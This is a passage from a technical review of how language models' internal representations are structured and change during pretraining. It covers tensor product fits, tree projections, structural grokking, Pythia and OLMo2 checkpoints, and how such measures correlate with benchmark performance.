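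Instead, Soulos and colleagues let a second recurrent network assign the roles. It reads the command and gives each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, and the whole model is trained to match the encoder's vectors. Substitution accuracy rose to 94.8%. The mixture weights could in principle carry information about the rest of the command, which would make the fit less simple than it looks. But when the researchers refitted the model with exactly one of the 50 roles for each word, accuracy was still 92.4%.

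The researchers could also work out what the roles meant. One occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after", so together they signal how the decoder should arrange the output. Most of the others marked a position within a part of the command. The researchers wrote rules by hand from the training commands, and these predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of test commands.

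Soulos and colleagues then edited the encoder's vectors. They subtracted the product for "opposite" from the vector for "jump opposite left", added the product for "around", and checked whether the output changed to alternating left turns and jumps. Even several such replacements in a row usually produced the correct actions. This shows that the decoder uses the individual parts, which replacing the whole vector could not show. However, the test commands came from a random split of the data, so the experiment does not show that this structure helps with harder kinds of generalisation.

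Learned roles fitted better than any hand-written scheme for three of the four sentence encoders, but for InferSent their error was only about 7% lower than that of a bag of words. This makes it less likely that McCoy and colleagues had missed the right roles, though a rule of a different form could still fit.

### Tensor products in large language models

Zhang and McCoy applied the method to Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their 29,645 sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. They fitted the final-layer vector of the full stop, which can contain information about the whole sentence because it comes last. On held-out sentences, the fit explained 64–74% of the variance, compared with 90–94% for three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

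Only three words vary in these sentences, so the variance that the fit leaves unexplained must come from interactions between those words or from imperfect fitting. Imperfect fitting does contribute. For EmbeddingGemma, one of the sentence models, the fit explained 92% of the variance in the main experiment and 99% in another with slightly fewer combinations of word and role.

Zhang and McCoy also derive four common interpretability methods from the same formula. If only the subject changes from "actor" to "linguist", all the other products cancel, and the vectors differ by

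W[(f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject],

where W is the final linear transformation, applied to the matrix written out as a vector. The difference is the same whatever the verb and object are, which explains why vector analogies work. A linear probe for the subject undoes W and then unbinds the subject role. A sparse autoencoder can have one feature for each pair of word and role. In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes, and the formula predicts the difference between the two vectors.

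Analogies, probes and autoencoders built from the fitted formula mostly performed about as well as the standard versions. A constructed probe for the subject was 99.7% accurate on Qwen3-8B, compared with 99.9% for a trained one, though on ModernBERT the figures were 90% and 99%. In the patching test, the models had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of the active sentence before it. Across layers and positions, the effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at above 0.999 in all three language models. This is evidence that the models use the fitted differences, at least for this sentence pattern.

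The autoencoders' reconstruction scores are weaker evidence, because an autoencoder only has to rebuild a vector it is given, while the tensor product fit has to predict the vector from three words. For Qwen3-8B, the constructed autoencoder explained 99% of the variance and the tensor product fit explained 71%.

None of these results requires the full tensor product hypothesis. Differences would still cancel, and patching would still work, if "linguist" had unrelated vectors as a subject and as an object, and a sentence's vector were the sum of one such vector per role. The fitted model could reproduce this mapping too. Its filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and its role vectors had four dimensions for three roles, so its linear transformation could map each pair of word and role to an unrelated vector. A good fit on ordinary test sentences therefore shows that a sentence's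 vector is a sum of vectors for its word-role pairs, but not that a word's vectors in different roles have anything in common.

Holding out whole pairs is a better test. Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position, refitted the model and used it to predict the held-out sentences. For the three sentence models, the explained variance fell only from 97% to 95% on average. This supports shared word vectors, but a bag-of-words model would also predict these sentences well if most of what "professor" contributes is the same in any role, so the result needs comparing with a bag-of-words fit. The results for the digit networks are more convincing, because copying and reversing depend on order. With one digit held out at each position, substitution accuracy on sequences containing those pairs averaged 94% (range 82% to 100%). Zhang and McCoy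 did not repeat this test on the three large language models.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a tensor product representation to the vectors of OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that linear probes can read the state of every square from these vectors. Lee and colleagues treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) as fillers. Their probe was about 99% accurate, as were the separate linear probes, but it used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

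The tensor product probe uses only about 14% fewer parameters than a probe with separate directions for each square needs. The latter needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total, because adding the same vector to all three directions for a square does not change the prediction. Still, the tensor product probe needs only 52 dimensions for 64 squares, which suggests that the squares share some structure, and its square vectors form a surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. Editing the model's vectors with either type of probe changed its predicted moves almost without error, though Lee and colleagues chose the strength of the edit separately for each test case. Because the edits worked with both types of probe, they do not show that the model uses the tensor product form rather than a set of separate directions.

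### Tree projections

Tensor products describe a single vector for a whole sequence. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) ask whether a transformer builds its vectors the way a tree-structured network does. Such a network computes a vector for "red apples" from "red" and "apples", then combines it with other vectors to form those of larger phrases. The vector for "red apples" is therefore the same in every sentence. In a transformer it can change, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the sentence.

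Murty and colleagues measure how much a phrase's vector depends on the rest of the sentence. They average the final-layer vectors of the phrase's words twice, once with normal attention and once with attention to words outside the phrase blocked, and take the cosine distance between the two averages. They score a tree by summing these distances over its phrases, and use an approximate search to find a tree with a low score. The method needs neither annotated syntax nor a fitted model.

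For example, "red apples fell" has two possible trees, one containing the phrase "red apples" and the other "apples fell". Suppose blocking the context moves the vector for "red apples" by 0.1 and the vector for "apples fell" by 0.5. The single words and the whole sentence occur in both trees, so the trees differ only in these two phrases, and the one with "red apples" has the smaller change. The tree score is the average change across all possible trees minus the smallest change, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 here. For an encoder that ignored context, the change would be zero for every tree, so its score would be zero.

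Murty and colleagues prove that the lowest possible tree cost is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured approximation. A large enough tree-structured network could output exactly the context-free vector for every phrase in the dataset, and its error would then equal the cost. But this argument allows the network to learn any combination rule, however irregular, so it has the problem that Andreas identified. If the two squares for Ann and Bob held the vectors of short phrases that never changed with the surrounding text, both would count as equally tree-like. The tree score measures independence from context, which helps when a known phrase appears in a new sentence, but not whether the model can work out the vector of a new phrase.

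Murty and colleagues trained encoders with two to six layers on COGS, on a list-manipulation task and on questions about US geography. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. On COGS and the list task, their trees also moved closer to the correct syntax, and kept doing so after a probe trained to predict syntax had stopped improving. This agreement was partly supervised, because the researchers used correct syntax trees to choose the layer from which to block attention. Encoders trained only to fill in masked words did not move towards correct syntax on either dataset tested, perhaps because the datasets were small.

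To relate the trees to generalisation, they saved checkpoints of four-layer encoders throughout five training runs on COGS and on the geography questions. Both the tree score and the match with correct syntax predicted accuracy on new combinations better than ordinary test accuracy did. But the correlations pool checkpoints from early and late in training, so any measure that keeps improving for as long as generalisation does would correlate well with it. Comparing runs at the same step, or training a model to be more tree-like, would separate the effect of structure from the effect of training time.

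### Structural grokking

Six months later, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the tree score to study much longer training. One task was to turn statements into questions. The training data fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary, since both turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" The rules give different answers on the test sentences. For "The dog that has barked can swim", only the main-clause rule gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?" The other tasks involved changing verb tense and closing nested brackets.

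Earlier studies had found that transformers failed such tests, with accuracies below 20%. Murty and colleagues attribute this partly to stopping training too soon. When accuracy on familiar sentence types had levelled off, average accuracy on the new types was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tenses. After 300,000 training steps, it had risen to nearly 90% for questions and nearly 80% for tenses. They call this delayed improvement structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later succeeds on new examples of the same kind. In structural grokking, the network can already handle new examples of the same kind before it replaces a simple rule with one that follows sentence structure.

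Murty and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, ten times each, and counted the runs that passed 80% on the new question and tense sentences. Models of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The tree score was highest at the best depth. Weight size and attention sparsity grew in every model and could not be used to pick out the best depth. This comparison of measures covers only three depths per task, so it is suggestive at best.

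All the models, including those that failed, learned trees close to the correct syntax. The successful models differed from the failed ones in how closely their computation followed those trees, which would explain why a probe can find syntax in a model that does not use it to generalise. Murty and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, and all their datasets came from simple artificial grammars. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that earlier research attributed the preference for hierarchical rules to the model's architecture or training objective, and emphasises the role of the training data instead.

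## Language models observed during pretraining

Murty and colleagues could detect structural grokking because they had saved copies of their small transformers, called checkpoints, throughout training. Large language models cost too much to retrain for every new measurement, so researchers depend on developers who publish checkpoints. They run the same text through each checkpoint and compare the resulting vectors. They measure training time in steps (updates to the parameters) or in tokens of training text.

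Few developers publish checkpoints, so the same models recur in most of this work. BERT has checkpoints from several training runs. Pythia is a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo2 models on far more text. SmolLM2 is a family of small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

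### Words first in BERT and Pythia

Conklin applied soft entropy to five training runs of BERT that differed only in their random starting points. The runs lasted 2 million steps, with a checkpoint every 20,000, and the measurements used 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. During the first 100,000 steps, the vectors of different words moved into separate regions. Token disentanglement then fell, while bigram and trigram disentanglement rose, because each word's vectors spread out to reflect its neighbours and so overlapped with those of other words. Conklin and Smith's small transformers had also learned words before contexts.

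The overall entropy of the small transformers' vectors also fell late in training, while that of BERT's vectors fluctuated slightly without any trend. Conklin suggests that models of general text may differ from networks trained on a single task, or that BERT's training stopped too early, since later work found BERT substantially undertrained. Training the same model for longer would help decide between these explanations, because its entropy should eventually fall if BERT was undertrained.

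Conklin also measured five runs of Pythia 410M. Its early checkpoints are much closer together, and they show an episode that BERT's could not have captured. At around step 300, all the measures spike. The entropy of the vectors falls sharply, and tokens, bigrams and trigrams together leave about 75% of it unexplained. The entropy then recovers as the vectors align with words, and a long growth of context information follows. (A caption in the thesis gives 2 million steps for these runs too, which must be a slip.)

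Late in training, Pythia's overall entropy falls again, unlike BERT's. Conklin thinks the architecture or the training objective may be responsible, because BERT fills in missing words from the text on both sides, while Pythia predicts the next word from the text before it. The two models also differ in size and learned from different text, so this comparison can't isolate either cause. Training one architecture on the same text with each objective would be a fairer test.

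### Reading the information plane

Conklin and colleagues plotted OLMo2 models on the information plane, where each checkpoint is a point and a training run is a path. The path moves right when the vectors gain information about the input (complexity) and up when they gain information about the following text (expressivity). Conklin and colleagues call movement to the left "compression". Their bound on it is the diagonal line where complexity and expressivity are equal, though this may not be a strict limit.

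The input and output labels are each one to four tokens wide, and Conklin and colleagues make a separate estimate for each width. For example, if each word in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing" is one token, the vector for "wooden" has the input label "wooden" and the output label "cabinet" at a width of one. At a width of two, the labels are "old wooden" and "cabinet are".

Training makes the output include more than the next token. Later positions attend to the vector for "wooden", so errors in predicting "are" and "missing" also change how the model computes that vector.

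### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

The measurements used 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text. In OLMo2 7B, complexity and expressivity both rise at first. At a width of one token, complexity then falls through most of pretraining while expressivity stays about the same, so the path bends left towards the line. It turns roughly when the model's loss begins to level off. OLMo2 32B follows a similar path. Conklin and colleagues interpret these paths as the fitting and compression phases that the information bottleneck predicts.

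At a width of one token, though, complexity can fall without the model discarding anything. Suppose the tokens a and b are equally common, and each follows "the" half the time and "my" the other half. Early in training, each token has its own bin. Later, the preceding word also affects the bin: "the a" goes to bin 1, "my a" and "the b" to bin 2, and "my b" to bin 3.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
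| Entropy of all vectors | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Information about the current token | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Information about the current and preceding tokens | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

In the information plane for single tokens, this change looks like compression, even though the vectors contain more information about the text than before. Something similar happens in real models. In BERT, token disentanglement (the same mutual information divided by a constant) fell without any loss of overall entropy.

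At larger widths, complexity and expressivity both fall late in the training of OLMo2 7B. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because long stretches of preceding and following text have nearly the same distribution, so a model can't compress one without the other. Sparse data could produce the same pattern. If most sequences occur only once or twice in the sample, both estimates are close to the overall entropy minus a constant, so they rise and fall with it. To test this, researchers could shuffle the labels at every checkpoint and repeat the measurements. Any change that remained would come from the overall entropy and the sample, not from a link between text and vectors.

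Even on that reading, OLMo2 7B's vectors seem to become more concentrated overall. By the paper's estimate, the last one to four tokens account for most of the information in the vectors. In OLMo2 1B, the current token accounts for a larger share of that information, and context for a smaller share, than in the larger models.

### Models that do not follow the path

OLMo2 1B completes the expansion, but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues also found exceptions outside the OLMo2 family. SmolLM2 1.7B expands and compresses but, unlike the larger OLMo2 models, does not approach the line. The smaller SmolLM2 models, with about 100 million and 400 million parameters, show hardly any compression, although their published checkpoints start late and may miss some of it. Pythia 1.4B follows the expected path, but Pythia 6.9B is still expanding late in training.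 Conklin and colleagues understate these differences when they write in a footnote that the SmolLM2 and Pythia models follow a similar pattern to OLMo2.

The paper explains Pythia 6.9B by undertraining, since Pythia models saw only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2 1B. It explains the weak compression of OLMo2 1B and similar models by their size, suggesting that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data. The approximate ratios of training tokens to parameters are consistent with both explanations:

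| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | 570 | Compresses and approaches the line |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Drifts away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Compresses but stays away from the line |

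On this account, compression happens at intermediate ratios, because with fewer tokens the model has not yet started to compress, and with more it lacks the capacity. But Conklin and colleagues proposed these two explanations after seeing the results, and together they allow either small or large size to explain why a model compresses too little. Each path also comes from a single training run. The comparison between the two Pythia models is the most informative, because both saw the same data for the same number of steps. Pythia 1.4B and OLMo2 1B also differ in data and design, so comparing them is less informative.

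Existing checkpoints would allow a test of undertraining. If 0.3 trillion tokens are too few for a model of about 7 billion parameters, OLMo2 7B should also have been expanding after that many. A more direct test would be to continue training Pythia 6.9B and check whether it starts to compress.

Researchers could test the explanation based on model size by training one small architecture on increasingly varied datasets, repeating the smaller datasets so that every run has the same number of training steps. If the complexity of the data matters, compression should weaken as variety grows. If compression weakens only with longer training, the ratio of parameters to data is the wrong explanation. Several runs per condition would show how much of the oscillation is due to chance.

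### Three spectral phases

Spectral measures, which describe how variance is spread over directions, give a different picture of the same models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* uses the final-layer vectors of the last token in 15,000 web texts. From them it computes RankMe, here based on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the vectors use. In OLMo2 and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the paper finds three phases:

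- In the warmup phase, while the learning rate is still rising, RankMe drops quickly and the model's output is repetitive.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, RankMe grows two- to threefold.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the dominant directions and RankMe falls.

The paper compares these phases with how closely a model's probabilities match simple statistics of its training data. For each token, it finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the data and counts which tokens follow it there. In 89% of cases this stretch is at most five tokens long. Pythia's probabilities match these counts most closely towards the end of the second phase. Accuracy on science questions rises through the second and third phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions rises mostly in the third.

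The paper concludes that models learn short-range statistics while their vectors expand, and long-range dependencies while the vectors compress. The late rise in TriviaQA scores is weak evidence for the claim about long-range dependencies, since answering trivia questions also depends on how many facts a model has stored.

Another experiment in the paper complicates the link between concentration and ability. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia 1B's vectors, accuracy on the science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. These directions are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this task.

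A simplified model suggests why the phases occur. It has linear vectors and a linear output layer, and is trained with the same loss as a language model. Gradient descent separates frequent tokens first, and each direction grows in proportion to its current size. As predictions for frequent tokens become more confident, the vectors use more directions. Rare tokens separate later and must reuse existing directions, because there are fewer dimensions than tokens. The dominant directions grow fastest, so RankMe falls.

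The simplified model expands but never compresses when tokens are equally frequent or when it has nearly as many dimensions as tokens. It doesn't compress under squared-error loss either. These controls identify causes within the simplified model, in which learning one example does not affect the others. The corresponding test for real transformers would be to retrain them with different token frequencies or a different ratio of vocabulary size to width.

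The paper also measured RankMe during the three stages of further training that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Tülu 3.1. Fine-tuning on sample answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised it. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, lowered it. On competition mathematics, the final model solved more problems than its predecessor when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. RankMe can fall as a model gains ability in pretraining and as its outputs narrow later, so a fall alone does not show whether the model generalises better.

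### Features that appear during training

Neither entropy nor RankMe identifies what a model has learned. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with crosscoders, which extend sparse autoencoders to several checkpoints at once. A crosscoder learns one shared list of features, but gives each feature a separate vector at every checkpoint. The length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints.

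They found two main groups of features. Some are present in the random network before training, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others begin to form later, mostly around step 1,000, and most of them persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most features also change direction so much around step 1,000 that their earlier and later directions are nearly at right angles.

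Features that respond to the previous token appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that continue repeated patterns or respond to wider context mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This agrees with Conklin's finding that context information keeps growing after word information is in place. A language model also rated 100 features from simple to complex, but the correlation between these ratings and when each feature peaked was only 0.31.

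*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies subject-verb agreement in three models of about a billion parameters. Pythia 1B's accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). At 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered most included detectors for word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion, there were features for plural nouns that refer to people. The features kept changing after accuracy levelled off, and by the end of training there were features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs.

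Early in training, the multilingual model BLOOM often had separate grammatical features for each language. By the end, languages written in Latin script shared many more of their most important features, while Arabic and Hindi shared fewer with the others. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their feature labels are partly subjective and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

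These results fit the idea that models learn words first and more general patterns later, but they do not exactly replicate Conklin's measurements. A feature for plural nouns groups different words together, whereas bigram regularity measures how one word's vectors vary with its neighbour. Much of what Bayazit and colleagues call abstraction could fall under token information or the residual in Conklin's analysis.

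### What the loss responds to

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) asked whether training acts on a property before a probe can easily detect it. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B, they trained linear probes for 12 properties, including part of speech and word frequency. They also computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to each vector, which shows how small changes to the vector would affect the loss. Their measure, Concept Energy, is high when an unusually large share of the gradient lies along the directions the probe uses.

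For example, suppose a probe uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions. Ten random dimensions would contain 1% of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's dimensions contain 8%, its score is log₂(8%/1%) = 3. If the dimensions of a probe trained on random labels for the same words contain 2%, that probe's score is log₂(2%/1%) = 1, and the Concept Energy is the difference, 2.

The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia 410M and 9 in Pythia 1B. However, this order depends partly on which point on the energy curve is used, and almost half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues used the highest peak instead of the first, the counts fell to 8 and 7. When they used the point at which half the total energy had accumulated, only 4 properties in each model showed the expected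 order.

Behaviour can change later still. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia 410M, the probe improved fastest around step 300, but accuracy on the grammar benchmark rose fastest around step 1,400. The true delay may be shorter, because until roughly step 1,000 the probe did not beat a baseline that looked only at the last word before the verb.

Word frequency showed the opposite pattern. Pythia 410M's predictions most closely matched plain word frequencies at step 256 and then diverged from them, but probes could still recover those frequencies from the model's representations. A property can thus remain in the representations after it has stopped dominating the output. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a property.

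### Phases that share a name

Pythia is the best place to compare the methods, because all of these researchers studied it:

| Source | Pythia models | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conklin | 410M | Entropy collapses near step 300, then word information grows | Context information grows and overall entropy falls |
| Conklin and colleagues | 1.4B, 6.9B | Complexity rises | Complexity falls in 1.4B and rises in 6.9B |
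| *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* | 160M to 12B | RankMe falls, then rises | RankMe falls |
| Ge and colleagues | 160M, 6.9B | New features form around step 1,000 | More context-dependent features appear |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 1B | Grammatical accuracy rises between steps 64 and 2,000 | Features change while accuracy stays level |
| Wang and colleagues | 410M, 1B | Concept Energy first peaks, often between steps 64 and 1,000 | Some properties peak again |

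Most of the early events that researchers have dated fall within the first 2,000 steps, or 1.4% of training, even though the studies used different methods and model sizes. This agreement is good evidence for a rapid reorganisation early in pretraining.

The results for the late phases agree much less. For Pythia 6.9B, Conklin and colleagues report continued expansion where the spectral analysis finds compression. Both can be correct, because RankMe falls when a few directions grow faster than the rest, even if the vectors remain as easy to tell apart as before. The spectral analysis also uses only the last token of each text, while the soft-entropy estimates use every token and average over layers. Computing both measures on the same vectors would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or from the choice of tokens and layers.

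The results for OLMo2 1B are also mixed. The spectral paper includes it among the models with three phases, but reports in a later experiment that more pretraining coincided with higher RankMe. It also says that OLMo2 7B may go through more rounds of expansion and compression. The phases may therefore repeat rather than form a fixed sequence that every model completes, which would fit the oscillation that Conklin and colleagues observed.

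The comparison with the information bottleneck is even looser. Ge and colleagues describe an early phase in which Pythia learns the frequencies of words and word pairs, and a later phase in which it forms features. They call this "deeply consistent" with fitting and compression, and Conklin and colleagues cite the work as support. But Ge and colleagues found that the total space available to features shrinks until around step 1,000 and then grows. The information bottleneck predicts the reverse order, with information about the input falling in the later and longer phase.

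*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows models of an artificial language and uses "compression" in yet another sense, for the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's probabilities. In this sense, a model compresses text more as its predictions improve, whether the entropy of its vectors rises or falls.

### Limits of checkpoint evidence

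Many things change together during pretraining, so the timing of a change does not show what caused it. OLMo2 7B begins to approach the line as its loss levels off, but its learning rate is also changing. In both Pythia and OLMo2, the learning rate falls during training, which makes later updates smaller and could affect how tightly the vectors cluster. To test this, researchers could restart a model from a checkpoint before the turn, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. If only the run with the falling rate compressed, the learning rate schedule would be a better explanation than an inherent tendency to forget.

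Across checkpoints of Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, the correlation between RankMe and accuracy on science questions ranges from −0.64 to −0.89. As with the tree scores of Murty and colleagues, this could arise simply because both measures change over training. The very small p-values were also calculated as if successive checkpoints of one run were independent, although each checkpoint develops from the last. The five runs of Pythia 410M could be compared at the same training step, though the sample would be small.

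To get causal rather than correlational evidence, Ge and colleagues removed features from individual checkpoints. Removing a few dozen could disrupt performance on agreement and other simple tasks, so those checkpoints relied on the removed features. But this does not show what made the features form, or whether a model that formed them earlier would generalise better.

Researchers can date a change only to within the gap between checkpoints. If BERT went through a collapse like Pythia's near step 300, it was probably over long before the checkpoint at step 20,000. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints about a factor of two apart, so they treat events closer than half that interval as simultaneous. Ge and colleagues had only eight checkpoints for the last two thirds of training, which makes late changes hard to date. Because Pythia's training data and their order are public, researchers could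 rerun the first 2,000 steps and save a checkpoint at every step, using about 1.4% of the original computation.

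## Finished models compared

Researchers measure the structure of many finished models' representations on the same text and check whether it predicts how well each model performs. This avoids the main weakness of correlations across checkpoints, which is that many things change together during training. But finished models also differ in size, data and training recipe, any of which could affect both the vectors and the scores. The cleanest comparison is between models that differ only in their random seed.

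### Twenty-five copies of BERT

The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained from a different random starting point. Their developers then fine-tuned each version on the GLUE tasks, training it further on examples of each task. They did this five times per task with different seeds. Conklin measured the 25 models on 10 million sentences of web text before fine-tuning and compared the results with their accuracy afterwards.

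Conklin concentrates on two of the tasks. In SST-2, a model decides whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion, which single words often give away. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Conklin treats this as a test of entailment, which is harder to judge from individual words. These are the rank correlations between structure and accuracy, where "word" refers to token labels and "context" averages the figures for bigrams and trigrams:

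| Measured before fine-tuning | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all vectors | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Share of word information | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Share of context information | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Word disentanglement | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Context disentanglement | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Word variation | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Context variation | −0.02 | −0.20 |

Models with more context information tended to do better on QNLI, and models with more word information tended to do better on SST-2. This fits what the tasks seem to require and suggests that no single structure is best for every task. The correlations are modest, though. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.41 means that the model with more context information is more accurate in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

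Some of the correlations in the table reflect the same finding. For example, when overall entropy barely differs between models, those with more word variation have a smaller share of word information. The correlations for these two measures are therefore nearly equal in size but opposite in sign (−0.14 and 0.14 for QNLI, and 0.25 and −0.24 for SST-2).

Conklin argues that structure probably drives these effects, because the models share their size, data and objective. But changing the seed can change many properties of a network at once. A good starting point could lead to lower pretraining loss, more context information and higher accuracy, without the context information causing the higher accuracy. Comparing accuracy with each model's pretraining loss would show whether the structural measures add any predictive power beyond the loss. The thesis also says that 2 million steps of fine-tuning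 separate the measurement from the test, which would make the prediction more impressive. But 2 million steps is the length of the MultiBERTs' pretraining, and fine-tuning was almost certainly much shorter.

### How many independent results?

Conklin correlated the structure of each of 25 models with the accuracy of its five fine-tuned versions. The published p-values match 125 data points (25 × 5). For example, the thesis gives a p-value of 0.005 for a correlation of 0.247, which is correct for 125 points. But there are only 25 different measurements of structure, each used five times. With 25 independent points, the QNLI correlation of 0.41 would have a p-value of about 0.04, and the SST-2 correlation of 0.25 would have one of about 0.23.

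The appropriate p-values lie between these extremes. If chance during fine-tuning caused all the differences in accuracy, the five scores for one model would be as independent as scores for five models. If the five scores were always identical, four of them would add nothing. In general, the 125 scores are worth about

125 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variance in accuracy that comes from the pretraining seed. If ρ is one half, this gives about 42, and the p-values become roughly 0.007 for QNLI and 0.12 for SST-2. A simple remedy would be to average the five scores for each model and correlate the 25 averages with structure.

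The significance threshold should also account for the number of comparisons. The table has 14 correlations, and an appendix to the thesis reports many more, covering all the GLUE tasks. Correcting for the 14 alone would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.004. The QNLI result passes this threshold if all 125 points are independent, but not if they are equivalent to 42 or fewer independent points. The SST-2 result fails in both cases. The link between context information and QNLI is therefore worth testing on new seeds and other entailment tasks, but these 25 models do not establish it.

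### What changes with size

Most finished models differ in size, so comparing them requires knowing how size affects the measurements. Conklin compared Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose vectors have between 128 and 5,120 dimensions. The entropy of whole layers rose steadily with size. Conklin finds this unsurprising, since longer vectors should contain more information, but the thesis's fixed temperature would raise the estimate for longer vectors even if they contained no more information.

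Entropy estimates from blocks of 32 coordinates are easier to compare across widths. These estimates fell in the larger models, and the 12-billion-parameter model's was close to the smallest model's. Conklin explains this with the Morse code analogy from the earlier work on small transformers, in which a longer signal can use a smaller alphabet. In larger models, the current word also accounted for a smaller share of the entropy, while its neighbours and the residual that none of the labels explains accounted for a larger share.

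Part of this could come from the method, because a wider model can spread the same information about a word over more blocks, which would reduce the word's share in each. But spreading would also reduce the share of context information, and that share grew, so the shift towards context is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the method.

Larger Pythia models are both wider and deeper than small ones. To separate the effects of width and depth, Conklin compared small BERT models that Iulia Turc and co-workers released in 2019. One set had 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768 dimensions, and the other had a width of 768 and between 2 and 12 layers. Adding width or depth increased context information and reduced the disentanglement of words, but width had a much stronger effect on context information. Only width made the vectors of different bigrams and trigrams easier to tell apart. Depth mainly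 increased the residual, which Conklin tentatively attributes to abstract grammar and meaning. Extra layers also give a model more chances to pass information between distant words, which labels of up to three tokens would miss.

These comparisons involve few models. The BERT family has only four widths, and even a perfect ordering of four models has an exact p-value of 0.08. In both the Pythia and BERT families, larger models contain relatively more information about context. Larger models also tend to score higher on benchmarks, so context information could correlate with performance across a mixed group of models only because both increase with size.

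### Forty-seven open models

Conklin and colleagues placed 75 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the information plane. They found that the models cluster near the line where complexity equals expressivity, and concluded that models from different developers converge on similarly optimal compression. However, their main plot uses three-token labels, and sparse data can push estimates based on such labels towards the line for any model. Adding an untrained network of each design to the plot would show how much of the clustering comes from training.

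They compared these measurements with the performance of 47 of the models, from six families, on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions from 14 fields, with ten possible answers each. GPQA tests graduate-level science, MATH Level 5 tests competition mathematics, and BBH tests various kinds of reasoning. MuSR requires multi-step reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, for example about word counts or required keywords. None of the structural measurements used these questions. Preference information was measured on pairs of better and worse answers, and the rest on 10,000 samples of general web text.

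| Measure | Correlation with overall performance | p-value | Correlation with IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 | 0.006 | |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | 0.575 | |
| Optimality | 0.52 | < 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | < 0.001 | 0.39 |

The first three measures use single-token labels. Better models had less information about the current token, but the amount of information they had about the next token did not clearly predict performance on its own. Optimality, the ratio of expressivity to complexity, predicted performance better than either of its parts. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.52 means that the model with higher optimality performs better in about 68% of pairs. The figure for preference information is about 78%.

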